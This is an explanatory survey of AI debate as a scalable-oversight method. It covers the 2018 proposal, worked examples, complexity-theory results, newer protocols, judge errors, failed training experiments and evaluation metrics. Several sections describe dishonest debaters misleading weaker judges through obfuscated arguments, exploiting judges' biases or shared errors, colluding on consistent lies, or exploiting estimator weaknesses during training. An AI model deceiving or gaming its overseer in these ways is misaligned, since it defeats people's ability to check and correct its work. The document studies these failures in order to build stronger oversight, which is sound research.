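# When AI debate gives a judge useful information, and how task difficulty affects it

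## What is AI debate, and what is it meant to give the judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot fully check the work. Two systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict is used either to decide whether to accept the answer or to train the systems that argued. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method.

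AI debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train language models. A model produces an output, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People can score a short summary reasonably well. They do much worse with a long research plan or a large change to unfamiliar software, and a wrong score teaches the model the wrong thing. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

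Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, compare the problem to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert, which gives the expert a strong incentive to be persuasive. Persuasive work is often also good work on a small job, but less so on a large one. Automatic checks, such as software tests, avoid this problem where they exist, but checks that capture everything that matters get harder to write as tasks grow broader. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from this difficulty and counts debate among the primary approaches to it.

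### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. On the easiest, a person can do the task and the system can learn by imitation. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot performing a backflip. On still harder ones, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken, and someone then has to point out the mistake. Debate is the natural limit of this progression, in which the systems trade objections until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

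In AI debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Both debaters can be copies of a single model that trains by playing against itself, as Go programs do.

The proposal illustrates this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument instead of covering every consideration (beaches, temperatures, the season), because each debater attacks whatever looks weakest in the other's case,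 and switching answers halfway through, for example to Hawaii, counts as conceding. A debate can therefore be short even when the full argument for an answer is enormous.

AI debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, although they also offered an analogy from complexity theory in which a limited judge can settle questions much harder than any it could answer alone. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. It also acknowledges that people might be poor judges, either because they are biased or because even the narrowest disputed point is too hard for them.

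Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so the only experiment in the proposal used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a whole digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the same classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. This result is encouraging, but the experiment is rather far from the real problem, in which the debaters reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues deliberately gave the debaters more information instead, and a judge that sees so little of the image can gain a lot from well-chosen pixels.

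### A debate over a small program

Current models can argue in words about work that the judge can see in full. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran such debates on competitive programming problems. One of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models played both debaters, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model was the judge.

One problem, "Construct a tree", gives the program two numbers, n and s. The program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there is no such tree. It must also keep the branching low, which does not matter here. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the only possible sums are 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a root with two children, and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, from a chain. In general, the smallest sum is 2n − 1, which comes from a star, a root with all the other nodes directly beneath it.

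The debate went as follows.

1. The proposer, the debater that gives an answer, wrote a program. At this point the judge had the problem statement and the code. It could not see the hidden tests that decide correctness, and it had to trace the code by reasoning, without running it. The program refused a request only if s was smaller than n or larger than the chain allows. The lower limit is too lax: for n = 3 and s = 3 the program prints a tree, although none exists.
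2. The critic, the debater that assesses the answer, read the program and chose whether to agree or disagree. The judge received this stance.
3. Proposer and critic each gave speeches over two rounds, which the judge also received. The critic argued that the lower limit was wrong, since a star already needs 2n − 1.
4. The judge gave its verdict on the program. It worked out the critic's bound for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program's tree added up to 5, and rejected the program.

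The verdict was right, as the program passed only four of ten hidden tests. When the same judge saw the code without any debate, it approved the program after tracing through the three examples from the problem statement and a trivial case with two nodes, none of which could have exposed the fault.

Debate is compared with conditions that remove parts of this arrangement. In consultancy, the proposer still defends its program, but there is no critic. Consultancy is "open" if the model chooses the answer it defends and "assigned" if the experimenters choose. An assigned consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given, which makes consultancy look worse than it needs to and debate look better by comparison. In the answer-only baseline, the judge sees the problem and the program but no speeches. In direct answering, the judge writes its own program without help.

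### Choices of format

The tree debate had one proposer and a critic who was free to agree. Other experiments are set up differently, which affects what a verdict means.

Experimenters can assign positions or let the debaters choose them. In the 2018 proposal the debaters choose, and nobody has to lie. The MNIST experiment instead assigned one side to lie, because if an honest debater beats every liar the experimenters can set against it, then honesty is the best strategy. Assignment also guarantees a disagreement. But in training, it would reward a model for arguing for what it believes is false, so Elasky and Nakasako let all participants choose in experiments published in February 2026. In halfway versions, one debater picks a side and the other must oppose it.

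A debate can also have two proposers, each with its own answer. The judge can then compare the answers, which is often easier than assessing one on its own. But both answers can be wrong, and a judge who must name a winner can't report that. Elasky and Nakasako therefore allowed verdicts in which both debaters win or both lose. This departs from the 2018 rules. Irving and colleagues had argued against a similar change because debaters who are both rewarded for honesty may learn to collude on a consistent pair of lies. That is little concern unless the debaters are being trained.

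Debaters can alternate turns or speak simultaneously. Alternating lets each debater answer the other's last point, but speaking first or last may itself be an advantage. Simultaneous turns remove that advantage because neither debater sees the other's current speech, but replies come a round late. Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous debates to be noisier and perhaps harder to learn. They suggested another remedy, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, although this doubles the judge's reading.

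The critic's instructions may matter most for the judge. If a critic must attack, it would object even to a perfect answer, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. When the critic is allowed to agree, its choice to agree or disagree gives the judge information before it makes any argument, provided that it disagrees more often with wrong answers than with right ones. In the debates they ran, Elasky and colleagues told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a program that the judge found correct.

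### A single verdict, or a way of training

The tree debate ended with a verdict on one program, and no model was trained on it. In the 2018 proposal, the verdict becomes a reward, training adjusts the debaters so that winning moves become more likely, and the process repeats over many questions. If false answers keep losing, the model should stop giving them. After training, the debate can be dropped, and Irving and colleagues have the system state only its answer. Buhl and colleagues build on the same idea for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, with training that continues while the agent is in use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a recent experiment of this type, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model during training.

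A one-off debate has to help the judge with the answer at hand. In training, individual verdicts can be wrong as long as the rewards favour good answers overall. But the debaters also adapt to the judge during training, and they may learn its weaknesses as well as the subject. A good one-off result is therefore only partial evidence that debate will work in training, so Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusions to one-off verdicts.

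"Debate" is also the name of a different family of methods. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes work from 2023 in which several copies of a model discussed a question until they agreed on an answer, which made their answers more accurate. In related methods, the copies take a majority vote. These methods have no separate judge, so no weaker party has to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They may well produce better answers, but they don't help a supervisor who couldn't check the original answer to check the new one.

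### Three difficulties

In debate, the proposer solves the task, the critic looks for a flaw in the answer, and the judge checks any flaw the critic alleges. These jobs can differ in difficulty, so calling the whole task easy or hard is too coarse.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which writing an answer, finding a flaw in it and judging the debate require very different levels of skill. The answer is a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Writing it takes an expert, and finding a mistake in it takes somebody able to read it all. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference. Both accept that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor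 has only one left adjoint, but Alice still denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who knows basic mathematics can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't switch to another step, because she claimed to have found the first mistake.

The example is optimistic, as its inventors admit. They expected it to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people can check statements full of words they do not understand, and whether a debater might slip in a bad step that the opponent misses. How hard an objection is to check also depends on the debaters, since one might present a flaw as a vague complaint about an algorithm, while another might present the same flaw by giving the judge two numbers to try.

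A solve rate is the share of tasks that a model gets right on its own. On the set of programming problems that included "Construct a tree", the model that played the debaters solved about 74% and the judge about 65%. These rates measure how hard the problems are to solve, but they don't directly measure how often a critic will spot a faulty program or whether the judge can follow the objection. A routine program may have a fault that appears only on very rare inputs, and a wrong answer to a very hard problem may be easy to refute with an example.

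### What counts as useful information

The arguments in a debate give the judge useful information if they make its verdicts more accurate than they would have been from the question and the proposed answer alone. The baseline should not be the judge's accuracy when it answers the question directly, because seeing a stronger model's answer already helps a lot. If the proposer is right nine times in ten, a judge who approves every answer will also be right nine times in ten without reading any arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes the related point that experimenters cannot separate what the debate added from what the judge already knew unless they account for the judge's beliefs before the debate.

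By this standard, a true statement may be useless. A critic's agreement may be valuable, for instance when it stops an over-suspicious judge from rejecting a correct program. A persuasive falsehood has negative value because it can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The value of a statement also depends on the judge. The remark that a star needs 2n − 1 helped a judge who had overlooked the bound and could verify it. It would not have helped a judge who had already worked out the bound, and it would have helped very little if the judge could not add up the subtree sizes.

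## Why should arguments between stronger systems inform a weaker judge?

The case for debate starts from the fact that a debater who defends a false answer has to defend every part of the case, while the opponent only has to refute one. Irving and colleagues wrote this into the rules, so a debater can win by showing a flaw in any one of the other side's arguments and may leave the rest unanswered. In human competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks for every argument they ignore.

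The judge benefits from the debate because the disputed part of an argument can be far smaller than the whole argument. But the opponent has to find that part, and much of the theory since 2018 deals with tasks where it can't.

### Halving a long calculation

Suppose a calculation has 1,024 lines, each of which changes a running total. One line contains an error, so the final total is wrong. The judge can check a line but doesn't have time to check them all. Alice, the proposer, defends the total. Bob, the critic, has done the calculation himself.

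1. Alice states the running total after line 512. She has now made two claims: that the first half leads from the agreed starting point to her midpoint, and that the second half leads from her midpoint to her final total. If both were true, the final total would be right, so at least one is false.
2. Bob compares her midpoint with his own. If they match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise the first half is wrong. He names the half he disputes.
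3. Alice states the total in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 lines to 512, then 256, and reaches a single line after ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
4. The judge checks whether Alice's total after that line follows from her total before it.

Alice gains nothing by lying about a midpoint, because that makes the first half false. If her answer is right, she can state true totals throughout, and any line Bob narrows the dispute to will pass the judge's check. A calculation of a million lines would need 20 rounds.

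Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below some limit. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for half of it, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they continue until one number is left. The judge adds and subtracts the counts along the way, then checks whether that number is prime. For a limit of 100 digits this takes about 330 rounds, even though no computer could count those primes one by one.

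Bob's only contribution is to choose which half of the remaining lines to check, and he has to choose correctly every time. If there is a single error in 1,024 lines, he needs ten correct choices to reach it. By guessing, he would reach it in one of 1,024 debates on average. If he picks the correct half 95% of the time, he reaches it in only about 60% of debates.

### The complexity result of 2018

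Irving and colleagues generalised the example using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater can give it evidence to check, it can answer those in NP. Adding an opponent who can object lets it answer questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further exchange can add another level. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit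 on the number of turns.

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here H is the judge and the x's are the debaters' statements. Alice can choose an opening statement so that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond, and so on until the judge says yes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

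The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move.
- The judge follows a fixed rule and never misapplies it, and the designers may choose the rule to suit the problem.
- The question has a precise yes-or-no answer.
- The steps under dispute are deterministic.

The last assumption matters for forecasts and simulations. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely unlikely, and Bob can't point to any single false line.

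Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem is best read as showing that a judge's weakness does not by itself severely limit what it can supervise, provided that the debaters are good enough and the judge is reliable on small questions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. They had repaired several faults in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument containing a fatal error that the opponent could not locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

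In a standard example, x is a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But to identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He picks a range more or less at random, Alice divides it further, and the debate almost certainly ends on a true claim, so Alice wins even though she doesn't know where her error is either.

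In this case Bob could offer the fast test as an argument of his own. The example separates knowing that an answer is wrong from knowing where it goes wrong, and the halving procedure rewards only the second. Bob's unsupported claim that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help the judge either, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can factor any number. When both debaters are strong but have limited computing power, one can sometimes easily make a false claim that would take the other too much computation to refute.

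### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power always has a winning strategy, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. The paper treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Each answer the judge requests counts towards the judge's work, while the debaters have learned enough about people to predict the answers.

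Their simplest protocol goes as follows.

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure. One of their examples is a set of written instructions for reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn.
2. Alice carries it out and records every step, including the ones that call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.
3. Bob goes through the record and names a step that he thinks is wrong.
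4. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. Alice cannot hide an error, because Bob can check the recorded steps one by one.

People also disagree, so a second version has Alice state how likely a person is to give a certain judgement. Suppose she says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study, and Bob objects. Human raters then look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Both debaters contribute to each random draw in the procedure, so Alice can't choose convenient outcomes as she could under the 2018 rules.

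In this version the number of judgements depends on how strongly the result reacts to small shifts in people's opinions, and it doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. But even for a result that reacts only mildly, the constants in the published protocol require millions of samples of the disputed judgement. Theorists seldom try to make such constants small, so this figure is a poor guide to how many samples a practical version would need.

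The largest remaining assumption is that a complete argument exists which people could check step by step, and that Alice can write it down. For a big software change, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation was short. The debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately, and the human verdict on the disputed step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

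### Prover-estimator debate: putting odds on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the bad part. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
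2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is mistaken and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In every round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new probabilities for its parts imply. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
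5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice again calls a composite number prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob can't tell which. He gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and adds that exactly one of them is not, which fits his view that the number is almost certainly composite. Alice can't find the range with the factor either, so she will usually pick a factor-free one, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she repeats the trick a level down, he is off by about one point. Her reward scales with his error, so she gets almost nothing unless she can locate the flaw herself, a task that previously fell to Bob.

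Honest provers now have a harder task, because Bob can slightly lower the probability of many true subclaims. If the main claim depends on all of them, these small errors add up. The protocol therefore requires "stability". A way of breaking up a claim is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε overturn the main claim with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find a drug effective, the claim that a majority do is overturned only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. This gives ρ = 4 no matter how many studies there are.

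The protocol does much worse on the long calculation. Each stretch is correct only if both its halves are, so ρ is 2, the same as the number of parts. The protocol's guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ with each round, so after ten rounds it is 1,024 times smaller, which is no better than letting Bob guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might back mathematical steps with machine-checked proofs and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

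An honest Alice will beat any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer all its subclaims. Against a dishonest Alice, some Bob of comparable power will limit her average winnings over many questions, though perhaps not on each one. Each additional subclaim in a round multiplies Bob's work by eight, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, and the theory only suits arguments with few parts per step. The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. The procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

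The protocol also rejects true answers for which Alice knows only a delicate argument. This is the safe kind of error, but it means the judge can't infer from Alice's defeat that her answer was wrong. The paper's current version (July 2026) corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### Objecting that an argument is too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. The other, Bob, may either dispute one part or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

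Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers support a claim, and a majority would settle it. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the papers she counts in favour, and each pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed one. After twenty picks, the chance that he has missed every time is at most about 0.3%. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him object.

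Bob no longer needs to be good at spotting errors. He still needs to know how to draw his sample, and debates have to be repeated. With ρ = 4 and arguments five levels deep, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. But honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To cover more delicate arguments, theorists will have to make assumptions about how human judgements relate to each other.

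### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort by the number of bits it must read from the question and the debate. They call the smallest sufficient number the problem's Debate Query Complexity.

Their main protocol works on circuits, which are computations made of elementary steps called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 13 for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

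More generally, debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the judge needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The formal statement also allows the judge some fixed advice for each length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, but that is the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. By their formula, a computation of a trillion gates could need 43 bits, which is still tiny.

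The measure leaves out how much Alice has to write and how hard Bob has to search for a flaw, and it assumes that both have unlimited computing power. The result shows that once somebody has found an alleged flaw, checking it can take very little work, even for enormous computations. It remains open whether this also holds when the debaters have limited power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't inspect.

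### Debaters who know the same things

Both sides of a debate are often copies of one model, so they may have the same knowledge. In the complexity results, the judge benefits even though both debaters know everything relevant, because they have opposite aims and more computing power than the judge. Irving and colleagues even suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

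Identical debaters are a problem when they share a blind spot. *TRACE* (2026), a paper about auditing the reasoning of AI agents, draws on a result by the economist Robert Aumann. Agents who start from the same beliefs and honestly exchange probabilities until these are common knowledge must end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. The paper also treats a discussion among copies of one model as roughly equivalent to a single model. An additional agent helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

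This is an approximation for designing group discussions, not a theorem about debates before a judge, and the guarantees for those debates don't require the debaters to know different things. But it does apply to the critic's role. If the proposer made a mistake because the model misunderstands a concept, a critic built from the same model may well misunderstand it too, and then the judge will hear no objection.

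### Judges who make mistakes

Every protocol so far relies on the judge to decide a small final question correctly. Irving and colleagues worried that people might get it wrong, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Bob's refutation may also rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues proposed a majority vote of several judges as one remedy.

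Voting helps when judges make independent mistakes, but not when they all make the same one. A debater who knows about a shared mistake can steer the debate towards it. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a jury of diverse judges could reduce this risk, since its members would be less likely to share an error.

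A judge can make such an error without getting any facts wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes instructions for generating debate turns in which one plan fixes the evidence and the conclusion, and a separate plan controls only how the text connects them. If the judge's verdict changes when only the second plan changes, the judge is responding to presentation. A dishonest debater could exploit that as easily as a factual misconception, and an honest Bob would have no false statement to point to.

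### Winning strategies that training may not find

An honest winning strategy is of little use in training if the debaters never learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters know a set of rules the judge might use to decide, but not which one it does use. Questions arrive one at a time. For each question, the proposer suggests an answer, the two sides argue, and they see the verdict but never the true answer. Success means making few wrong suggestions in total.

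They construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating critic still raises objections, but chooses the ones whose verdicts will help both sides learn the most about the judge's rule. A critic whose only goal is to win has no reason to choose objections this way. The cases show that the best way to play against a known judge can differ from the best way to learn about an unknown one. Because they are specially built, they don't show that adversarial training usually fails.

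The same paper shows that a judge's errors can multiply in learning through debate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. But for any constant d greater than one, Lechner and colleagues find debate problems that can be learned with only d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but that take at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds. With d = 5, 100 judge errors could cause on the order of 500 mistakes. So even a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model.

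In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model from Meta, and debated reading-comprehension questions on passages of several thousand words. Much stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) decided the final subclaims by majority vote. For up to 100 rounds, Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every round to match these models' verdicts and the prover in every fifth round to earn more reward.

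The training failed, either because the provers found ways to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or because the debates stopped carrying information. Guan and Hou trace this to three assumptions of the theory: that arguments are stable, that the prover can break a claim into checkable parts, and that the estimator gives the best possible response to the prover's strategy. They conclude that the incentives don't fit the training method, and that the models' small size isn't the only cause of the failure.

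The experiment is weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Some of the untrained estimator's apparently perfect scores came from debates in which it had failed to output a valid probability, so the model had trouble following the rules. The judges were also stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges who are weaker. Still, in theory, good results are only guaranteed when debaters play near their best, and this experiment shows that training doesn't automatically produce such debaters. Elasky and colleagues make a similar point about the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which requires training that converges and explores enough strategies, and a reward signal that developers can trust.

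### What the theory asks of a task

Debate can inform a weaker judge only if the task can be broken down and everyone agrees on how the parts combine. Calculations and programs easily meet this condition, but a judgement that weighs several lines of evidence may not. Irving and colleagues expect debate to handle such evidence well if the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about more complicated cases.

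Under most of the rules, the critic must also be able to find the flaw with about as much effort as the proposer spent on the answer. The 2025 and 2026 rules relax this requirement for arguments that rest on a lot of evidence, because a false conclusion then needs many false parts and a random check has a fair chance of hitting one. If a proof has a single bad line, the critic still has to find it.

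Finally, the judge must be able to check the last step and must judge it correctly for valid reasons. The judge in "Construct a tree" did this with one small test case.

None of this limits how hard the task can be to solve. The prime count can be split in half repeatedly until only a quick test of one number remains, so debate fails there only because no real critic could tell which half is wrong.

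## How can one tell whether the debate helped?

Whether a debate helped depends on what one compares it with and how one scores the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B debate mathematics problems before a smaller judge, gpt-oss-20B. The judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 defined below, was 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer. Debate therefore looks useful compared with consultancy, but not compared with showing the judge the answer alone. The critic may have done no more than offset the harm from the proposer's speeches.

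### What each baseline rules out

Four baselines give the judge progressively more help, starting with direct answering, where it gets none. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compares both debate and consultancy with this baseline. If debate can't beat direct answering, the judge didn't need the debate. But beating it proves little, because the proposer's answer alone can help the judge a lot. In another experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged answers to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. It could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a further problem with reading-comprehension experiments. The debaters may have read a text that the judge can't see, so the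 judge has less information when it answers alone.

The answer-only baseline removes this advantage, so any further gain has to come from the speeches. In the February 2026 experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as judges who read debates or consultancies.

In open consultancy, the judge also sees the proposer's defence of its answer. If the judge does better with debate than with open consultancy, the stronger model's explanation wasn't enough on its own and the critic contributed something.

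The critic also uses extra computation, and a second run of the strong model might have helped in any role. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems with two consultants, who each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work. The judge assessed both answers. With the stronger pair of models, macro-F1 was 0.717 with two consultants and 0.695 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the weaker pair, adding the second consultant lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638. Extra computation therefore didn't explain the critic's effect in this preliminary test. The comparison is imperfect because the second consultant discusses its own answer, while the critic discusses the proposer's.

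None of the four baselines separates the effect of the critic's argument from the effect of its stance alone. That would take another condition, in which the judge learns only whether the critic agrees.

A baseline can also do badly because of how the experimenters set it up. The original prompt in the programming experiment told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, but the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 7, and they treat the smaller figure as the more robust estimate. Trained debaters should likewise be compared with trained consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) makes this comparison.

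### Consultants who must defend wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and a judge believes whatever the model argues when it acts as a consultant. In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, the judge is right 90% of the time. In assigned consultancy, where a coin flip decides which answer the model defends, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the judge is right 75% of the time after a debate, debate does 25 points better than assigned consultancy and 15 points worse than open consultancy.

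In a debate, someone always argues for the right answer, while an assigned consultant argues against it half the time. Sudhir and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, say that if debate outperforms assigned consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing, but too weak a basis for choosing the best protocol.

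Open consultancy has the opposite weakness. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts that answer. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well, although it involves no oversight, and it would fail completely if the model started to lie.

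Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for testing whether debate improves verdicts on the answers that models give today. Assigned consultancy is a stress test against a model that tries to mislead the judge. Its results are much easier to interpret when experimenters report them separately for consultants defending right answers and those defending wrong ones.

### The scores, worked on one example

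A judge can err by approving a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). The programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge on 976 problems. The proposer got 73.7% of them right. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Right answers approved (TP) | Right answers rejected (FN) | Wrong answers approved (FP) | Wrong answers rejected (TN) |
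|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 686 | 33 | 85 | 172 |
| Consultancy | 685 | 34 | 158 | 99 |

The abbreviations stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. All the common scores combine these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 858/976 = 0.879 | 0.803 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 85/257 = 0.331 | 0.615 |
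| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] | ½ (0.954 + 0.669) = 0.812 | 0.669 |
| Youden's J | TP/(TP + FN) − FP/(FP + TN) | 0.954 − 0.331 = 0.623 | 0.338 |
| Macro-F1 | ½ [2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)] | ½ (0.921 + 0.745) = 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 115,187/170,897 = 0.674 | 0.434 |

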